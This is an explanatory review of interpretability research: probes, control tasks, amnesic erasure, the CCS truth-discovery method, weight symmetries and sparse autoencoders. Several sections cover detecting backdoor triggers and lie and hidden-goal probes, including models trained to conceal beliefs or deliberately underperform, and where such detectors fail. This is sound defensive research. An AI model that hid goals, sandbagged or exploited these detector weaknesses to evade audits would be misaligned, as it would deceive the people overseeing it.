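# How far learned neural network representations can be inspected, shared and reused across systems

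## Where a network keeps what it has learned, and what counts as recovering it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. What the trained network can do depends on the final values of its weights. No weight is labeled with the fact or skill it supports, and two networks that behave alike can have quite different weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that explains networks by their internal computations, try to find out what a network has learned. Whether their findings, or the learned material itself, can be used in a second network is a separate question.

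### From text to activations

Most of the evidence concerns language models, nearly all of them transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, which is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, computes something, and writes the result back by addition. If x is the stream before a layer, the stream after it is x + F(norm(x)), where F is the layer's computation and norm rescales the vector to a standard size.

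The computation in each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel, each making a "query" vector at the present position and a "key" vector at every position it may draw on. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's "value" vector the head copies over. The feed-forward step then works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number separately through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the hidden neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

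An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one position of one input. It may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some concept varies, so its dot product with an activation measures the concept. A probe is a small classifier that learns such a measurement from examples. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change what the model does.

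Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to turn it into a chat assistant.

### Stored knowledge and the input that calls it up

The weights stay the same from one input to the next, whereas activations exist only while the network runs. Elhage and colleagues discuss a transformer with no layers, which can only predict the next token from the current one. Its two matrices, multiplied together, form a table of these predictions. If training has linked "Barack" to "Obama", the link is always in that table, but it affects an activation only when "Barack" appears in the text.

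Most inspection tools work on activations, so they detect stored knowledge only when an input activates it. This makes it hard to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger phrase switches on. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most, to the model's activations. The analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but failed when there were only ten. An auditor who does not know the trigger has no triggered prompts to include, so Zhong and Raghunathan instead analyse the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model.

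The rule has a large exception. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. In 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, from false facts about baking to risky financial advice, the average difference still pointed to the subject. A language model acting as investigator identified specific details of the training over 30 times better with these differences than by prompting alone. However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. This suggests that the effect comes from overfitting to one subject, so auditors cannot count on it in models with broader training.

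### Four meanings of recovery

Someone who reports having recovered knowledge from a network may be making any of four claims:

1. A tool can decode the property from the activations.
2. The model uses the property in producing its output.
3. A person can state what the network has learned.
4. Someone can locate it in the weights and change it there.

None of these guarantees the others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss how decoding information from a network gets confused with showing that the network uses it, and they trace this confusion to early probing studies. They note that neuroscience had the same problem. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

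Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences such as ([{}]), where the model must work out which bracket to close next. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. Further interventions indicated that the decodable directions help to set up this attention link, so the deletion result shows only that the model can do without them at the point where they were deleted.

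A network can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations flips the answer, even though probes recover little about the count from them. An effect on the output doesn't establish what a component does, either. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable an attention head, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with that compensation.

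A model can encode facts that it does not state in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then compared scoring methods by how often each ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A linear classifier on the model's activations beat every score based on output probabilities, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% to 57% across models. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it. The researchers had to supply that answer themselves, so the method can identify a correct answer among candidates but gives no way to extract one that nobody has proposed.

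Finding an internal state in a network is a separate task from stating in words what it represents. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, note that work on chess programs has found some concepts that people can identify and others specific to the machine. Even when a word seems to fit, it is a label that a person chose. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs, and in poor light to horses as well, correlation alone cannot settle whether it stands for "dog" or for "dog, or horse in poor light". They propose asking how the rest of the system uses the state, so a trustworthy statement of what it represents depends on evidence of use. Machine learning researchers generally use "representation" more loosely, for any internal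 encoding of a property, which is enough for most engineering purposes.

The hardest claim to establish is that a network stores something it has learned in particular weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted triggers such as "Quartz ledger:" in small models. A statistic on the weight changes, computed without running the suspect model, ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. But when Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the statistic had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the mechanism did not depend on the weights in which the trigger was readable.

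Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found something similar for facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at one place in the network, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Across 652 facts, the places that tracing picked out did not predict where editing the weights would succeed. The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

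### Why nothing is shared automatically

A direction that passed all these tests in one network could still be useless in another. For example, if two hidden neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the layer adds up the same terms in a different order and its output stays the same for every input. But a tool that monitored one of those neurons by its position would now be monitoring the other.

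Rotating a network's activations is a more thorough way to change its internal numbers without changing its output. Suppose model A represents a sentence's sentiment s and formality f as the activation (s, f), and the next layer multiplies this by the weights (3, 1) to get 3s + f. Model B is identical except that its first layer rotates the activation by 90 degrees, to (−f, s), and its next layer's weights are rotated by the same amount, to (−1, 3). Its output is (−1)(−f) + 3s, which equals model A's output of 3s + f.

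Suppose a sentence has s = 0.9 and f = −0.4. Model A represents it as (0.9, −0.4) and model B as (0.4, 0.9), and both output 2.3. A probe along the direction (1, 0) returns 0.9 in A, which is the sentiment, but 0.4 in B, which is the formality with its sign reversed. Steering fails too, because adding (1, 0) to the activation raises A's output by 3 and lowers B's by 1. If B's representation is rotated by some other angle θ, the old probe returns the mixture s cos θ − f sin θ, and the correct probe for B is (cos θ, sin θ). If θ is known, one multiplication by the rotation matrix corrects the probe or steering vector, but comparing the models' inputs and outputs cannot reveal θ.

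A transformer's hidden neurons allow reordering but not rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that a non-linear function that acts on each number separately is unaffected by the order of the numbers, but a rotation mixes them before the function acts, which changes the result. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) sets out the exact symmetries, because aligning two models' weights is a step towards merging them. In the table, activations are rows that matrices multiply from the right.

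| Part of the transformer | Change that leaves behaviour the same | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | Reorder the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second alike | None |
| Attention heads | Reorder whole heads | Standard attention |
| Queries and keys of a head | Q becomes QM, K becomes K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible M | Some position encodings allow fewer choices of M |
| Values and outputs of a head | V becomes VM, O becomes M⁻¹O | Standard attention |
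| Gated feed-forward part | Scale each channel of the ungated branch, and undo the scaling in the next matrix | Gated designs only |
| Residual stream | Rotate by G: reading matrices W become GᵀW, writing matrices become WG | Normalisation gains folded into neighbouring weights |

The condition on the last row matters in practice because RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides the stream by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. A rotation doesn't change the size, but it does interfere with the gains unless they are first multiplied into the next matrix. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, found that if the gains stay in place, the only permitted changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Coordinate 17 of one model can therefore equal minus coordinate 203 of a functionally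 identical model. The older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, permits reordering but only allows all the signs to be flipped together. Relabelling seven models in the permitted ways changed their output scores by at most 0.00013.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested full rotation directly in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They gave a 200-million-parameter model a normalisation with one shared gain, then rotated every matrix at random, and the loss barely changed. Ordinary training does affect the coordinates, though, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 reached extreme values. They suspected that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and rotating back yields the same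 model under plain gradient descent but a different one under Adam. Adam therefore favours the axes over other directions, but it treats all the axes alike, so they can still be freely reordered.

These symmetries hold exactly between deliberately constructed twins. Networks from separate training runs compute somewhat different functions, so any correspondence between them is approximate and has to be fitted. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine 70-million-parameter models that differed in their random starting point. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of learned features, did worse than a constant guess when McCann moved it from one model to another. After a fitted rotation, it explained nearly as much of the variation as it had in its original model. Sweeney found that only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates matched stably between separately pretrained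 models of different generations. But Sweeney sought a one-to-one match of coordinates, which a rotation need not provide, and the models differed in more than their starting point. Models fine-tuned from a common base kept 96% or more of their coordinates in place.

How much of this an outsider can check depends on access. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider who has it cannot tell models A and B apart. White-box access exposes the weights and activations, which differ between A and B but are unlabelled numbers. This raises three questions: whether people can read what a network has learned from those numbers, whether they can transfer that interpretation or the learned material itself to another network, and what an auditor who has read something inside a model can justifiably conclude about what the model will do.

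## Probes: classifiers trained on a model's activations

Probing trains a small classifier on a network's activations and leaves the network unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) describes it as one of the most prominent ways of analysing language models, but also reviews studies that exposed its weaknesses.

### Training and testing a probe

To test whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", runs the model on each, and saves the activation at one layer. Researchers usually use the activation at the final token, because attention can gather information from the whole sentence by that point. They then train the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest.

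Most probes use logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average training activation μ from each activation h and compute

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w, the probe's direction, until the probabilities fit the labels. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write the quantity to minimise as

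(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and b is an offset. The first term grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large values in w, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training data.

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. It sets w = μ_true − μ_false, the vector from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses these probes, which it calls "mass-mean", at the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Whether w is optimised or computed from means, it is specific to one layer of one model, and using it in another model takes further work.

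Many papers report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value of 0 means the probe separates the groups perfectly but scores the negatives higher.

### Whether the network or the probe did the work

A high score may mean that the network has organised its activations by the property. But activations usually preserve which words were in the input, and a flexible classifier with enough data could learn the task from those alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger with made-up labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence, so that "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn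 these labels only by memorising them word by word. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two tags, noun and verb, and 1,000 test words, 900 of which also occurred in training. A probe that memorises perfectly gets the 900 familiar words right on the control task, where each word's label is random, and about half of the other 100, so it scores about 95%. Suppose probe A scores 96% on the real tags and 95% on the control, while probe B scores 94% and 60%. Their selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 1 point for A and 34 points for B. Probe A is more accurate, but B's result is better evidence about the network, because B memorises poorly and memorising could account for A's score.

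Hewitt and Liang found much the same contrast in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a probe can more easily identify the word from the first.

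Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the task does not much resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probe that obtains labels through a prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations cannot hold anything useful for a random task.

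Recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

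Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct labels probabilities p(yᵢ | hᵢ), sending them costs

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits.

Bob also needs the probe, so its complexity has to count. One version of the method adds the cost of sending the probe's weights. Another, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any compression, which costs t₁ log₂ K bits if there are K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

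L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | its activations),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples produces a short code.

On ELMo's first layer, the code length was 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random tags, although the probe's accuracies were fairly close (97.5% and 91.9%). On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was misleadingly higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but code length was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267. Voita and Titov repeated this last comparison with ten probe designs and found that accuracy was misleading in eight of them and code length in none.

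### Comparison with an untrained network

Some of what a probe reads may owe nothing to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. In probing, the counterpart of the salmon is a network with random weights. The paper trains the same probe on B randomised copies of a network and computes

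p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The first test used probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The probes did clearly better than random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better on the trained network than on the randomised copies at any layer. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different vectors, and a single word such as "terrible" can reveal the sentiment. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

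The third test was whether Pythia-160M, a small open model, encodes the latitude and longitude of places. A probe on the model's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing those vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and at the end of the network the margin was well beyond chance. This comparison kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so it measures what the layers add. The model also learned the geography in the word vectors. Voita and Titov made a similar comparison with ELMo. A probe tagged parts of speech with 91.3% accuracy from the trained word vectors alone, 95.7% with random layers on top of them, and 97.8% with the trained layers.

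### Erasing what the probe found

A probe can pass all these checks and still read something that the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the property and watching what happened to the model's predictions. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. They therefore train a linear classifier, remove its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w, the removal step is

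h′ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w,

after which w · h′ = 0. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before the model predicts a word. With its activations intact, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | After erasing random directions |
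|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech matters to BERT's word predictions, since erasing it does far more damage than erasing random directions. A probe can easily decode the start of a phrase, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property would hurt BERT's predictions.

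They also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is weaker. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, the targeted and random removals left the same accuracy, 4.67%. The result for phrases is also limited, because BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the last one, just as the bracket-matching transformers of Sharma and colleagues could do without nesting depth at the point where it was deleted.

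### Finding truth without labels

All the probes described so far learn from labels that people supply, which makes it hard to find out what a model has learned about questions that people cannot answer or answer wrongly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which replaces labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

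The method turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the model's activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. A linear probe p then gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises the average of

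[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term of the loss penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second stops it from outputting 0.5 for everything, because a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The final answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

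Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the prompt to make further wrong answers more likely. This substantially lowered direct accuracy only in UnifiedQA, where it fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while CCS stayed above 82%.

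Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also minimise the CCS loss. For any yes/no feature h of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss. The first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. Which feature CCS finds in practice depends on which is most prominent in the activations.

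Their experiments confirmed this. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. CCS did no better than chance at predicting the reviews' sentiment, and in many training runs it predicted the appended word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported what an expert called Alice thought of the film, and CCS learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Language models constantly represent what various people believe, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the same confusion to affect similar future methods. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the fault to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the final word, but doesn't guarantee that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

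### Answers a model ranks correctly but does not give

With labels, a probe can show that a model encodes more facts than it states, as the results of Gekhman and colleagues in the previous section indicate. They define knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method. Among all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

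A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations has a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant.

One example asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the candidates by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to generate them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and using the probe did so in all eight.

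The test questions covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, each paired with a wrong answer the model had also produced. When they used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they manually added the correct answer to the candidates. The probe's advantage may come partly from its training on labelled answers, which the output-based scores did not have. The experiment does not show how the probe would do on other kinds of question.

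### Truth probes on new data

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on other statements in the same model. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes separated true from false simple statements almost perfectly. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", however, their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they classified true statements as false and vice versa. In those layers, the probes had mostly learned an association that reverses when the sentence contains "not". From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Probes could detect the truth of arithmetic and counting statements only in later layers, and they worked less well as the number of steps increased. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probe found.

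Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. They trained one probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or mathematics. The cosine similarity between two probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was usually below 0.5, and more similar probes transferred better. Even a probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

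*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, reports that probes trained only on simple statements also worked well on logical variations and short question answering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, with evidence that models have both a general truth direction and separate directions for particular domains. The general direction is useful for detection, but the domain-specific ones work better for steering. The paper also finds that training a model to be an assistant moves one kind of falsehood, telling users what they want to hear, further from the rest in the model's representations.

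### Probes for lies and hidden goals

Lie detectors also do worse on unfamiliar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five deception probes, three of which reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training set. The best probe scored 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Almost all of the probes did well on the new dataset in which, as in training, lies and honest answers differed only in the instructions. On the other, in which they differed in what the model said, the best score was 0.706. An older probe on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.964 on the same data, so model size may matter.

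A model that lies because a prompt tells it to may also differ from one that has learned to conceal something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two cases in *Did you lie?*. They first prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion weights, to give false answers to trivia questions that they could answer correctly. Detection worked, and tended to work better in more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberately poor performance in mathematics. Three detection methods that had balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction did worse on the trained models. A probe designed around follow-up questions such as "Did you lie?" fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. An earlier type of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities fell to about 0.5.

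Cooney and colleagues also show that the earlier evidence was weak. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and they found little sign of such beliefs in most of the seven families of models trained to lie that they surveyed. They avoided this problem by choosing models whose written reasoning contained the hidden belief. They also found that a well-known result, in which a probe caught 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, came from a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and that the corrected figure was 73.2%.

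Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported success with hidden goals, the setting where these probes had failed. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half the transcripts contain a falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the labels do not depend on what any particular model believed. The most flexible probe in the paper is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once.

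In the test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. The transcripts had identical structure, with the reasoning removed. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of lies with 3% false alarms. The visible text gave the probe nothing to go on, so the usual worry about memorisation in such a flexible probe does not apply here. The information must have been in the activations, and the earlier failure does not show that it was missing.

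It is less certain that the probe responds to the falsehood itself. Training a model to have a goal may leave other traces that appear whenever someone mentions that goal, and the two models differ in those too. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses of a lie detector. An auditor can use a signal that merely accompanies lying to decide where to look. But claiming with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal would require a detector that responds to belief, and they judged that to be well out of reach of the methods they tested.

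## Sparse autoencoders and single neurons: finding units of meaning without labels

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought of in advance, and it nearly always needs examples labelled with that property. To find out what else a model represents, researchers need a method that produces its own list of concepts. They can start with the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers. Suppose a neuron is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. By the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, that neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. If every neuron behaved like this, researchers could read a network by listing the concept each neuron corresponds to.

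In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field accepted this and turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups studied individual neurons again and found them easier to interpret than expected.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are almost perpendicular. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes superposition as storing concepts along these almost perpendicular directions.

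A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Three concepts can be assigned directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first concept is present, the activation is v₁, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies the first concept. If the first two concepts occur together, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. If all three occur, the vectors cancel and none of the concepts is detected.

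Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time. Language seems to meet this condition, since most concepts come up rarely. The example also shows why single coordinates would be hard to interpret. The first coordinate is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the concept directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation h, with d entries, into a longer list z of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

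z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ keeps the feature activations from going negative and sets many of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of feature directions, weighted by z, plus a fixed offset. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z),

where S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, either by adding up the feature activations or by counting those above zero. A popular variant called TopK has no need of this penalty, because it keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

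In the two-dimensional example, an SAE could use v₁, v₂ and v₃ as both its encoder and decoder directions. For the activation 0.8v₂, the dot products are −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, so z is (0, 0.8, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. A dictionary built on the two coordinate axes could also reproduce this activation, but would need two active features, with sizes 0.4 and 0.69. The sparsity penalty is lower for the first dictionary, and this difference is the only thing that leads training towards the concepts.

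Anthropic's 2023 dictionary split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Later dictionaries often have over 100,000 features. Their reconstructions are imperfect, and small errors can greatly affect the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's predictive performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

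### From a feature to a label

Training yields thousands of numbered features without names. Researchers usually name them in four steps:

1. They run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and record where each feature is active.
2. They give a language model the passages in which the feature is most active and ask it for a short explanation.
3. They test the explanation on other passages. In "detection" scoring, a language model sees only the explanation and must pick out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain words marked and must judge whether those are the activating words.
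4. They change the feature's activation and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

For the last step, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation, replace the chosen feature's value z_f with a fixed value α, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f,

where d_f is the feature's direction in the decoder. Steering with an SAE is thus ordinary steering along a direction that came from the dictionary instead of from labelled examples.

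### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what a layer represents, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it reads the input of a feed-forward step and learns to predict that step's output. Each of its features therefore links a pattern the layer detects to a change the layer makes.

Researchers can then replace the feed-forward steps with transcoders, run the model on a prompt, and trace which active features contributed to which later ones and to the predicted token. The result is called an attribution graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found features that activate most strongly at particular character positions within a line. Together, these features let the model predict where the line will break.

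The graph describes the replacement, which may not compute its outputs the way the original does. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this by comparing Jacobians, tables of how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's was only about 0.3. A transcoder can evidently predict a layer's output fairly well yet respond quite differently to small changes in its input.

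### Different seeds, different dictionaries

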